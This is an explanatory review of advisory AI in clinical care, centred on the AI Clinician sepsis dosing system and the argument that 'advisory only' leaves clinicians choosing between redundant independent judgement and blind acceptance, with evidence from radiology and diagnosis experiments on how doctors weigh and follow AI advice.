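# The clinician's dilemma with advisory AI: independent judgement or blind acceptance

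## Advisory AI in the clinic and the dilemma it creates

An advisory system is software that gives a clinician a recommendation, prediction or warning about a patient but leaves the final decision to the clinician. Some hospitals already use the simpler kinds. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* (2026) describes one that ran on live electronic records in the region's acute hospitals. It flagged patients at risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can shut down the organs, and prompted staff to assess and treat them sooner. Alerts like this leave the choice of treatment open, while more ambitious systems propose a specific treatment, including the dose.

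The advice takes roughly the same route either way. Staff and bedside monitors add data to the electronic record during routine care. A model turns figures from that record into a risk score, a flag or a suggested dose, which appears on a screen, sometimes with an explanation. The clinician responsible for the patient reads it and follows it, changes it or carries on as before, and no treatment is given unless they order it.

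Advisory AI seems reassuring because, if a treatment goes wrong, there is a doctor who chose it, who could have chosen otherwise, and whom the patient or family can ask for reasons. The software seems to have the same standing as a reference book or a colleague's suggestion. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argued that accountability is less secure than this suggests. (Ibrahim Habli is a computer scientist and Zoe Porter a philosopher, both then at the University of York; Tom Lawton worked at Bradford Teaching Hospitals.) Their core argument takes only a few sentences, but they developed it using one particular system, whose details matter to the argument.

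### The AI Clinician

Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to suggest drug doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care. When sepsis drives blood pressure dangerously low, doctors raise it mainly by giving fluid into a vein and vasopressors, drugs that squeeze the blood vessels. In the traditional approach described by Habli and colleagues, doctors set a target for mean arterial pressure (usually above 65 mmHg), give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and add vasopressors if the shock persists. Doctors increasingly doubt that one target suits every patient, and they still disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors, so there is no agreed right answer for judging either the doctor's decisions or the software's.

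The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour windows and described each window by 48 features, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs already given and fluid balance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the same system, describes how a clustering algorithm then assigned each window to one of 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose bands, the lowest being zero, so there were 25 possible actions in any state.

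A Markov decision process ties the states and actions together. This is a mathematical model in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on the present state and the action taken in it, and on nothing earlier. The developers estimated the chances by counting: of all the windows in which patients in state *s* received dose pair *a*, how many led to state *s′*? They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the software would choose only among treatments that doctors had actually used with some frequency. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100. The value of a state under a given dosing rule is then

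V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, *a* is the dose pair that the rule assigns to *s*, T is the probability of moving to *s′*, R is the reward on arrival, and γ is a discount factor. The developers set γ at 0.99, so that a late death counts almost as much as an early one. Starting from a random rule, the algorithm computes V for every state, switches each state to the dose pair with the highest expected value, and repeats until no switch brings an improvement. The clinician would see the end product of all this as a suggested dose of fluid and a suggested dose of vasopressor for the patient in the bed, renewed every four hours.

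Habli and colleagues acknowledge that software that recalculates every four hours does not get distracted, as doctors do, and is not prone to clinical inertia, which means leaving a treatment unchanged although the patient has changed. But they add that inertia may not always do harm, and that a model with no memory of earlier states can recommend abrupt jumps in vasopressor dose that go against normal practice.

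The developers derived the dosing rule from the records of a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 past admissions to 128 other American hospitals, without treating any patients on its advice. Their method, weighted importance sampling, estimates how well a rule would have done from patients whom doctors treated by a different rule. For each window, it divides the probability that the software's rule would give the dose the patient got by the probability that the doctors would give it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight. Patients whose doctors happened to choose the software's doses therefore count heavily, and the rest count for almost nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the software and 56.9 for the doctors. The software recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave; patients had received vasopressors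 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time on its advice.

That wide margin is an estimate. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a survey of the method the AI Clinician uses, Zhao (2026) notes that importance sampling can vary wildly from sample to sample. A deeper problem, according to Zhao, is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons only partly recorded, so a comparison of treatments partly reflects differences between the patients. Habli and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept.

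They also gave an example of missing data. Patients lose fluid through the skin and breath, but no device enters these losses in the electronic record. The software, working from 48 numbers, one of which is wrong, might therefore suggest more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the bedside can see is already waterlogged. Strictly, a missing loss would make the patient look wetter on paper than in the bed, so the example better illustrates a wrong fluid balance in general than the direction of the error. Their second example is about judgement. A doctor may disregard a bizarre blood result because somebody probably mishandled the sample, while the model may take the figure as it stands.

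### What became of it

When the developers published their results in October 2018, the biomedical research centre behind the work named a trial in UK hospitals as the next step (Imperial BRC, 2018). Aldo Faisal, one of the senior researchers, said in the same announcement that an intensive care doctor sees roughly 15,000 patients in a career, whereas the system had learned from nearly 100,000. That larger figure includes the test data. The dosing rule came from four fifths of the Boston admissions, a little under 13,700, which is slightly fewer than the 15,000 patients Faisal estimated for one doctor.

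The UK work began with a study called XP1, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the software was to run in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, processing patient records without showing its output to the doctors on duty. A second study, XP2, was to put it on bedside computers in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the public registry entry, describes XP1 as complete and XP2 as groundwork for a large randomised trial, with a planned enrolment of 64 doctors and patients combined. According to MedPath, the investigators planned to ask the doctors whether each suggested dose looked appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically.

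The first copy still lists XP2 as "not yet enrolling". Another, *AI Clinician XP2*, was last updated in February 2023, with completion planned for June 2023. Its status is "unknown", which the registry assigns when the completion date has passed and the sponsor has not confirmed the entry for a long time. Neither study seems to have published results.

The group's work continued with *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a safety assurance study of the AI Clinician that Habli co-authored. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a screen of advice. The doctors chose doses, saw the recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves,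 some of them deliberately unsafe, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to advice but provides little evidence about the AI Clinician's accuracy. The researchers remark that such tools have been slow to reach the bedside because of concerns over patient safety and clinicians' trust.

Similar systems have not got much further. Zhao finds many dosing policies in the literature on healthcare reinforcement learning but little evidence from actual use. Another survey, *Beyond Prediction* (2025), reports that when researchers tried the AI Clinician's model on emergency-department data, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. The estimated benefit of a newer sepsis recommender, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), again comes from weighted importance sampling, this time with 6,928 past patients. Emory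 University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports a timing error in the large majority of reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including some by the researchers who found it. The usual way of preparing the data shifts events slightly in time, so the model sometimes uses a later event to predict an earlier one. If the test data contain the same shift, the scores look excellent. In the researchers' simulations, the resulting systems recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. This finding concerns the literature as a whole and is not by itself a judgement on the AI Clinician, but it is a reason to give good retrospective scores less weight.

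No published trial result gives grounds for trusting the AI Clinician's doses, so any check on a particular suggestion has to come from the clinician at the bedside.

### Accountability, liability and safety assurance

A person is morally accountable for a decision if others can fairly ask that person to answer for it, and can blame or praise them for it. Habli and colleagues use "moral accountability" interchangeably with "moral responsibility". They follow a view, common in philosophy for the past half century, that blame and praise are social practices that express resentment or gratitude at how other people have treated us. In a hospital, this kind of accountability guards against complacency and supports the patient's trust that the doctor means well. Patients have no basis for that trust in software, because software has no goodwill.

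Many philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, hold that moral responsibility for an action depends on two conditions. The person must have had control over the action (the control condition) and must have sufficiently understood it and its likely consequences (the epistemic condition). Failure to meet either condition excuses the person, unless the loss of control came from recklessness or the ignorance came from negligence.

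Habli and colleagues accept that a doctor using the AI Clinician meets both conditions for the final choice. But they call that choice "only half of the picture", because the doctor has handed over part of the thinking, the interpretation of the data. The doctor cannot intervene in the calculation once it is running, cannot be sure that it reflects his or her clinical intentions, and does not know how the system arrived at the dose. Workload also puts pressure on the choice, as does automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, despite evidence that it is wrong. On this account, both conditions are already somewhat weaker before the doctor has done anything with the advice.

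Legal liability means being answerable in law for harm, and it can exist without moral accountability, or the reverse. A hospital may owe damages for an error even if nobody there deserves blame, while a doctor may deserve blame for carelessness that happened to hurt no one. Habli and colleagues left the law aside, but in later work with others they warned that the clinician risks becoming a liability sink, a person who absorbs the legal liability for a system's errors while having little control over them.

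Safety assurance means showing that confidence in a system's safety is justified. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. A safety case is useful partly because engineers must state their assumptions, which other people can then question. The method suits the AI Clinician less well than it suits an infusion pump, whose correct behaviour engineers can specify in advance. Nobody can fully specify good sepsis treatment, and a safety case written before the system enters use goes out of date as medical practice changes and clinicians adapt to the system.

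### The dilemma

Habli and colleagues argue that describing a system as only advisory leaves the clinician with "two equally undesirable choices", even if one expects accountability to be secure because a human still decides. Clinicians can spend the time to form their own opinion about the best course of action, in which case the system adds little value, or they can accept the advice blindly, which further weakens both the control and the epistemic condition.

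A doctor who examines the fluid-overloaded patient before looking at the screen notices the swelling and gives no more fluid, but has already done the work that the software was supposed to help with. A doctor who orders the suggested dose without examining the patient gives more fluid to someone who already has too much and, if the family asks why, can say only that the system recommended it.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

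1. The clinician either forms an independent opinion on the case or does not.
2. If the clinician forms one, the advice adds little value.
3. If the clinician does not form one, the clinician accepts the advice blindly.
4. Blind acceptance weakens the control and epistemic conditions of moral accountability.

Conclusion: advisory status does not secure accountability at a worthwhile benefit.

The numbering is a reconstruction, and it shows that the four claims differ in kind. The first has the form of a logical truth, though the opinion could come before or after the advice, and on every case or only some. "Changing what the system shows and when it shows it" and "Dividing cases between the clinician and the system" examine arrangements that try to use this flexibility. The second concerns what happens to decisions when a doctor who already has a view receives another one. Experiments can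 measure this, and "Forming an independent judgement: what the advice still adds" reviews them.

Premise 3 moves from having no independent opinion to accepting *blindly*. But a doctor might have good reasons to think the advice reliable in cases of this kind, and so follow it without rechecking. The section "Accepting advice without checking it" examines how often doctors follow wrong advice and when they can have good reasons for relying on it. Premise 4 is an ethical claim. The proviso about recklessness and negligence matters here because a doctor who could have checked the advice but didn't may be at fault for the ignorance that would otherwise excuse them. "Who is morally accountable when the clinician follows the advice" examines this premise. The two sections after it cover the same problem in law, including legal liability and rules that require the clinician to be able to review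 the advice.

Habli and colleagues also claimed that the dilemma affects safety assurance, because the system to be assured now includes the clinician. This claim could hold even if any one of the four premises failed. An excessive dose recommended on screen is dangerous only if the doctor accepts it without checking, so testing the software alone cannot establish how safe the treatment will be. The safety case needs to cover the clinician and the advisory system together, since together they produce the decision. Habli and colleagues wanted a dynamic safety case, which engineers would revise with evidence from actual use, and they wanted developers and safety engineers to share moral accountability for harm to patients. They had no measurements of how clinicians behave with such systems and asked for some. "Assuring the safety of the clinician and the system together" discusses this claim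 and the attempt to build a safety case for the AI Clinician itself.

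## Forming an independent judgement: what the advice still adds

Premise 2 is that advice adds little to an opinion the clinician has already formed. Whether this is true depends on what the advice is for. It might be meant to make decisions more accurate, save the clinician time, or make care more consistent, so that similar patients get similar treatment whoever is on duty.

Forming an independent opinion first takes away most of the time saving. A clinician who reaches a decision unaided and then reads the advice will take longer than without the advice, and longer still if the advice conflicts with that decision. Software might save time elsewhere, for instance by sorting a queue of scans, but not on the judgement itself.

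Doctors make mistakes, and a second opinion can expose a mistake only if it differs from a first one. A clinician who starts from the software's answer loses some of that protection, so an independent view seems more like a precondition for accuracy than an obstacle to it. An independent view can limit gains in consistency without preventing them, because clinicians' judgements become more alike only as far as they revise them towards the same advice. Clinicians who always keep their first opinion stay as varied as they were.

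### A thousand cases

Suppose a clinician and an advisory system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot. The clinician is right in 850 cases and the system in 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong. Both are then right in 765 cases (85% of 900) and both wrong in 15 (15% of 100). They agree in these 780 cases because the question has only two possible answers. They disagree in the other 220, where the system is right in 135 and the clinician in 85.

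A clinician who always keeps their own view gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right, and one who always yields gets 900, the same as the software alone. Settling every disagreement correctly would give 985. The other 15 errors would remain because the clinician and the software agree on the wrong answer, so nothing signals a mistake.

Real clinicians will fall short of 985. A clinician must settle more than 85 of the 220 disagreements correctly (about 39%) to beat his or her own unaided score, and more than 135 (about 61%) to beat the system alone. Even tossing a coin over every disagreement would give 875 on average. Premise 2 is about the lower threshold, because the clinician it describes starts from 850. Whether the clinician adds anything to the system is a separate question, covered in "Dividing cases between the clinician and the system".

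Agreement between the clinician and the system is also useful, because the answer they share is right 98% of the time, compared with 85% for the clinician alone. The 220 disagreements include 135 of the clinician's 150 mistakes, so a clinician who has time to review some cases knows which to reopen. A disagreement should also make the clinician much less confident. The chance that the clinician is right falls from 85% to 39% when the system disagrees, unless the clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.

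Two clinicians with this accuracy who made errors independently would give the same answer for 745 of the 1,000 patients. If every doctor in the hospital always accepted the system's answer, they would agree on all 1,000, but they would all be wrong about the 100 patients the system gets wrong.

Assuming independent errors is generous, because a radiologist and an algorithm often look at the same image, and a blurred image is hard for both. Let *k* be the number of patients whom both get wrong. If the overall scores stay at 850 and 900, the two disagree on 250 − 2*k* patients, the system is right in 150 − *k* of those, and perfect adjudication gives 1,000 − *k* correct answers.

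| Patients both get wrong (*k*) | Disagreements | System right in | Agreed answers that are right | Best possible score | Share of disagreements to settle correctly to beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent errors) | 220 | 135 | 98% | 985 | over 61% |
| 60 | 130 | 90 | 93% | 940 | over 69% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 89% | 900 | impossible |

As the overlap grows, the advice catches fewer mistakes, and agreement between clinician and system is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last row, the clinician also makes every error the system makes, so the best policy is to defer to the system every time. The advice would still lift the clinician from 850 to 900, but the clinician's opinion would contribute nothing. Different information keeps the overlap small. The AI Clinician's 48 numbers do not include the swelling a doctor sees at the bedside, so the doctor has some chance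 of being right where the software is wrong.

The example also counts every error as equal, but a missed clot and a false alarm have different consequences and occur at different rates. According to Knowable Magazine, tests for uncommon diseases tend to produce many false positives because most people who take them are healthy. Many of the disagreements may therefore be false alarms that someone has to spend time dismissing.

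### When the clinician and the system disagree

Habli, Lawton and Porter, with seven co-authors, later considered the clinician who decides first and checks the software's advice afterwards. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this avoids the problem only when the clinician and the software agree. If they disagree and the clinician cannot see how the software reached its answer, the clinician faces the original choice between treating it as a knowledgeable colleague and largely ignoring it in favour of their own judgement. In the example, deciding first would settle the 780 cases where the two agree and leave the other 220 as difficult as before.

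They are right that the clinician still has to choose, but the advice helps by narrowing that choice from 1,000 cases to 220 and identifying which ones they are. Besides deferring to the advice or ignoring it, the clinician can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague.

Breast screening has relied on a similar arrangement for decades. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles the cases on which they differ. Programmes fund the second reading because two people miss different cancers. Double reading supports the claim that independent opinions improve accuracy, but not that they save time, since every image has to be read twice.

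The parallel is also inexact. A third reader has not taken a side in the dispute, whereas a clinician who disagrees with an advisory system has to judge a dispute they are part of. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, also point out that two physicians who disagree can exchange arguments, while a physician and a decision-support system cannot, even when the system gives some explanation of its output. This is less clearly true of language models. Lawton and colleagues thought it plausible that such a model could discuss its advice with a clinician much as another member of the team would.

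*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) provides good evidence of how clinicians handled disagreements with software that gave no reasons. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used neural networks, for lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the software's result, and the two differed in most of the cases observed, far more than the 22% in the example.

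Only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses as a result. Their tool circled suspected nodules on CT scans. When it circled something they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One of them, puzzled by three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When they found no nodules and the tool circled none either, they were relieved and felt more confident in reporting the scan as clear.

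The breast specialists each saw over 100 patients a day, at under three minutes per case. They glanced at the software's marks and mostly dismissed them, and one called the tool "just another step for me to do". The bone-age radiologists' problem was that they had nothing further to look at. They judged a child's age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard picture per year of age, while the software gave answers like 11 years 8 months. Rechecking the X-ray against the book rarely changed their minds.

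Using the tools took the radiologists extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases. The lung specialists thought the extra time was worthwhile. It is unknown whether their patients did better, because the researchers had no long-term outcomes to check the diagnoses against, and a radiologist who "blows off" a mark may be right to do so. The study does show that clinicians can avoid the choice Lawton and colleagues describe if they have richer evidence to return to and enough time to examine it. A CT scan provides such evidence because it contains more than anyone takes in on a first pass, which may not be true of a single hand X-ray.

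Reconsidering a case when the AI disagrees might also help later patients, even if the clinician's answer for the current one stays the same. The philosophical paper *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical practitioners can improve their practice by working out whether to keep or change their own judgements in response to AI, if they can understand how it arrived at its recommendation.

### How much weight clinicians give the advice

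Often there is nothing more to examine, and the clinician has to decide how much the advice should count. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in four conditions: with the chest X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with AI predictions added, and with both added. The AI was CheXpert, which uses only the image. It dates from 2019, so it is old software, although the current version of the paper is from August 2026. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. For many chest abnormalities, an expert consensus of this kind is the best standard there is.

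Some of the radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients' cases without the AI predictions and then again with them, which closely resembles a clinician forming an independent judgement before seeing the advice. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of the conditions affected accuracy.

The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the algorithm's by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, which was not given to the algorithm, cut their average error by 4%.

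This is about as direct a confirmation of premise 2 as one could ask for, at least on average. The average hides gains and losses that cancel out, though. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the algorithm was unsure, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that nothing was there. Extra information should not do harm to somebody who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their beliefs. Simplified, it is

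log(odds after the advice) = *b* × (evidence in the prediction) + *d* × log(odds from one's own reading)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the prediction if the abnormality is present divided by its probability if the abnormality is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only evidence that was not already in their own reading.

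The version that best fitted the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the advice far too little weight relative to their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist is undecided, at even odds, and a prediction would justify odds of nine to one if it were entirely new evidence. The radiologist's estimate should rise from 50% to 90%, but with *b* at 0.26 it rises to only 64%.

Their other error was to treat the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have the abnormality, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the algorithm puts it at 40%. Taken alone, 40% is evidence for the abnormality because it is higher than 20%, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence becomes more confident. But the algorithm processed the same shadow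 and still gave a lower probability than the radiologist did, which is probably a reason to become less confident. The researchers estimate that the two ways of counting the evidence would move the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings, and the radiologists did worse with the advice in those cases.

Combining each radiologist's estimate with the algorithm's in the best way would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the algorithm alone. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, that is a rise from 0.85 to 0.88. The gain is much smaller than the one from 900 to 985, as one would expect when the errors overlap. So premise 2 holds for these radiologists, but for a different reason from the one Habli and colleagues had in mind. The advice could still add plenty to the radiologists' own opinions, but they combined the two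 badly.

If radiologists struggle to combine the advice with their own judgement, training might help, but the experiment gives only modest encouragement. The radiologists had already studied 50 examples of the algorithm's output and read about its performance, few of them thought it inaccurate, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Still, 48% of them improved with the advice. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from advice. That fits older research on advice between people. Psychologists call leaning too heavily on one's own view egocentric discounting, and the studies that Ammeling and colleagues review find that the more confident people are, the less weight they give to advice.

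Unlike CheXpert, a language model can be questioned by the doctor using it, but an early trial gave a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run by video conference in November and December 2023. According to eWeek, it involved 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, who were still in specialist training, in two groups of 25 with 60 minutes each. One group could use ChatGPT and the other had only conventional resources. Goh and colleagues found that access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, while the model alone scored higher than either group.

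The software on the doctors' screens could evidently have given them better answers, but most of that benefit did not reach their diagnoses. Some doctors may have rejected a correct suggestion, and others may never have asked the question that would have produced one. A trial of 50 doctors could also have missed a modest benefit, and models from 2023 are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model would help a doctor.

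The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments from many fields, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The coin-tossing clinician is a crude example of the second case, scoring 875 when the unaided clinician scores 850 and the system 900. Premise 2 concerns the comparison with people alone, so the average gain counts against it, although the X-ray experiment and the language-model trial found no such gain.

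To find out what happens to the gains, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. Researchers can therefore tell when clinicians changed their minds and whether they should have. The paper uses these studies to illustrate a formal theory of when a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, but does not present them as a controlled test of that theory.

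Clinicians in most experiments are new to the software, and their habits may change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have overcome a mistaken distrust of good advice, or they may equally have come to depend on the software and examined scans less carefully. Agreement rates cannot show which happened. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the X-ray experiment, described his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, although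 mortality is a blunt measure of whether a scan was read correctly.

In the same study, each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled but diagnostic speed stayed stable, so the increase probably had more to do with how the hospitals distributed the work than with faster reading. Consistency remained poor, with some radiologists rejecting half of the clots that the software flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. A flag's effect on the patient therefore depended a good deal on who read the scan.

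## Accepting advice without checking it

Premise 3 equates having no independent opinion with accepting advice blindly. In the earlier example of the fluid-overloaded patient, several doctors might all follow an on-screen suggestion to give more fluid.

A doctor who gives the fluid dose recommended by the software without examining the patient, and with no idea how often the software is wrong, is accepting the advice blindly. Another doctor sees swelling, which is evidence against giving the fluid, but gives it anyway on the assumption that the software must have detected something. This is a clear case of automation bias. A doctor who used to examine every patient before accepting a dose, but stopped after months of sensible suggestions, has become complacent. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system and links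 it especially to highly reliable systems.

A doctor can examine the patient and still go wrong, because the doctor's opinion isn't independent of the AI's advice. If the AI has suggested dehydration, the doctor may look for signs of it, find a dry mouth and stop there. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Finally, a doctor might skip the examination because the software has been right about nearly all patients of this kind and somebody competent is watching for the exceptions. Following unchecked advice for reasons this good is warranted reliance. The patient comes to the same harm, but the doctor's reasons are different, so premise 3 fails if doctors can have such reasons for following an advisory system.

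### Acting on a laboratory result

Doctors routinely rely on information they haven't checked. Suppose a laboratory reports a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L, which is high enough to cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and the doctor starts treatment without repeating the test. Few people would call this blind acceptance, although the doctor has no independent opinion about the potassium level and couldn't form one by looking at the patient.

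The doctor has good reasons to trust the potassium result. Laboratory staff regularly run samples of known concentration through the analyser, so they know how large its errors are and notice when it drifts. The doctor also knows that potassium results usually go wrong because red blood cells burst in the tube and leak potassium into the sample. Laboratories look for this and mark the affected results. The doctor's trust is still limited, and he or she will probably send a second sample if the patient looks well and the heart tracing is normal.

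Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that laboratory analysers supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI systems supply the interpretation. A doctor given a potassium level still has to decide what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it, but has much less to decide when given a suggested dose of vasopressor.

An AI recommendation could meet the same standard, but the doctor's own experience with the system will rarely be enough to show that it does. If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that its first *n* answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that is wrong a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of getting its first ten answers right. A run of 300 correct answers is barely enough to rule out an error rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level, and to confirm those answers the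 doctor would have to find out what happened to all 300 patients.

Someone other than the clinician has to measure an advisory system's accuracy, but hospitals have sometimes used systems before anyone independent had tested them. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before its first independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed these errors, and Sánchez points out that they could hardly have done so because they see alerts one patient at a time.

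Better evidence exists for some narrow tasks. Sánchez cites a trial of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Among 900 people with diabetes, it identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. A clinic that knows these figures, treats similar patients and keeps checking the results has grounds for relying on the system similar to those for relying on a laboratory.

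Relying on a treatment recommendation is harder to justify in this way. Laboratory staff can check a potassium measurement against a sample prepared with a known amount, but the correct dose for a sepsis patient isn't known, so a recommended dose can't be checked like this. The justification would have to come from trials showing that patients do better when doctors follow the advice, and the AI Clinician has no such trial. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, because relying on advice without checking it can be reasonable, but it is close to true for a system like the AI Clinician, because doctors have so little reason to rely on it. The next section considers whether warranted reliance also preserves accountability.

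### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Unchecked advice causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag something and the clinician misses it too.

Commission errors predate modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians in ordinary practice, who had the tracing to check, caught about three quarters of the mistakes but accepted about a quarter, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

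Sánchez reports an eye-tracking experiment on omission errors in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The experiment can't reliably estimate the size of the effect, because it had only ten readers and its test set deliberately included many errors. But it compared the same people reading with and without the AI, which many experiments on wrong advice don't do.

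The absence of an alert can mislead because people take it as good news, and how much reassurance it justifies depends on the system. The published figures for the Epic Sepsis Model imply that roughly 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. Among patients whom the model never flagged, the figure would still have been between 5% and 6%, so the absence of an alert gave a nurse almost no reason to be reassured.

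### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Experiments can test for blind acceptance in the strict sense, because doctors who pay no attention to whether the advice fits the case will follow wrong advice as often as right advice.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays each to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had. The radiologists rated the advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no difference to how often they or the other physicians reached the right diagnosis.

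Sánchez describes a similar experiment with mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence in the product. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

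In both experiments, a doctor who gave a wrong answer to a case with wrong advice may have followed the advice or made a different mistake. The last column of the table is therefore an upper limit on how often doctors followed wrong advice. The percentages in the first two rows follow from Gaube and colleagues' published results.

| Readers | Right answers with right advice | Right answers with wrong advice | Wrong advice followed, at most |
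|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, Gaube and colleagues | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Other physicians, Gaube and colleagues | 75% | 38% | 62% |
| Inexperienced readers, Dratsch and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced readers, Dratsch and colleagues | 81% | 25% | 75% |
| Very experienced readers, Dratsch and colleagues | 82% | 46% | 54% |

The inexperienced mammogram readers' results fit blind acceptance almost exactly. They agreed with 80% of the correct suggestions and may have agreed with up to 80% of the wrong ones. The very experienced readers and the radiologists reading chest X-rays clearly did not accept advice blindly, since they followed correct advice much more often than wrong advice, but they still misjudged about half of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

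Neither experiment included readings without advice, so the gap between the first two columns mixes the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline, and accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without advice. The percentages are a poor guide to error rates on a ward, because about a quarter of the suggestions in both experiments were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answers.

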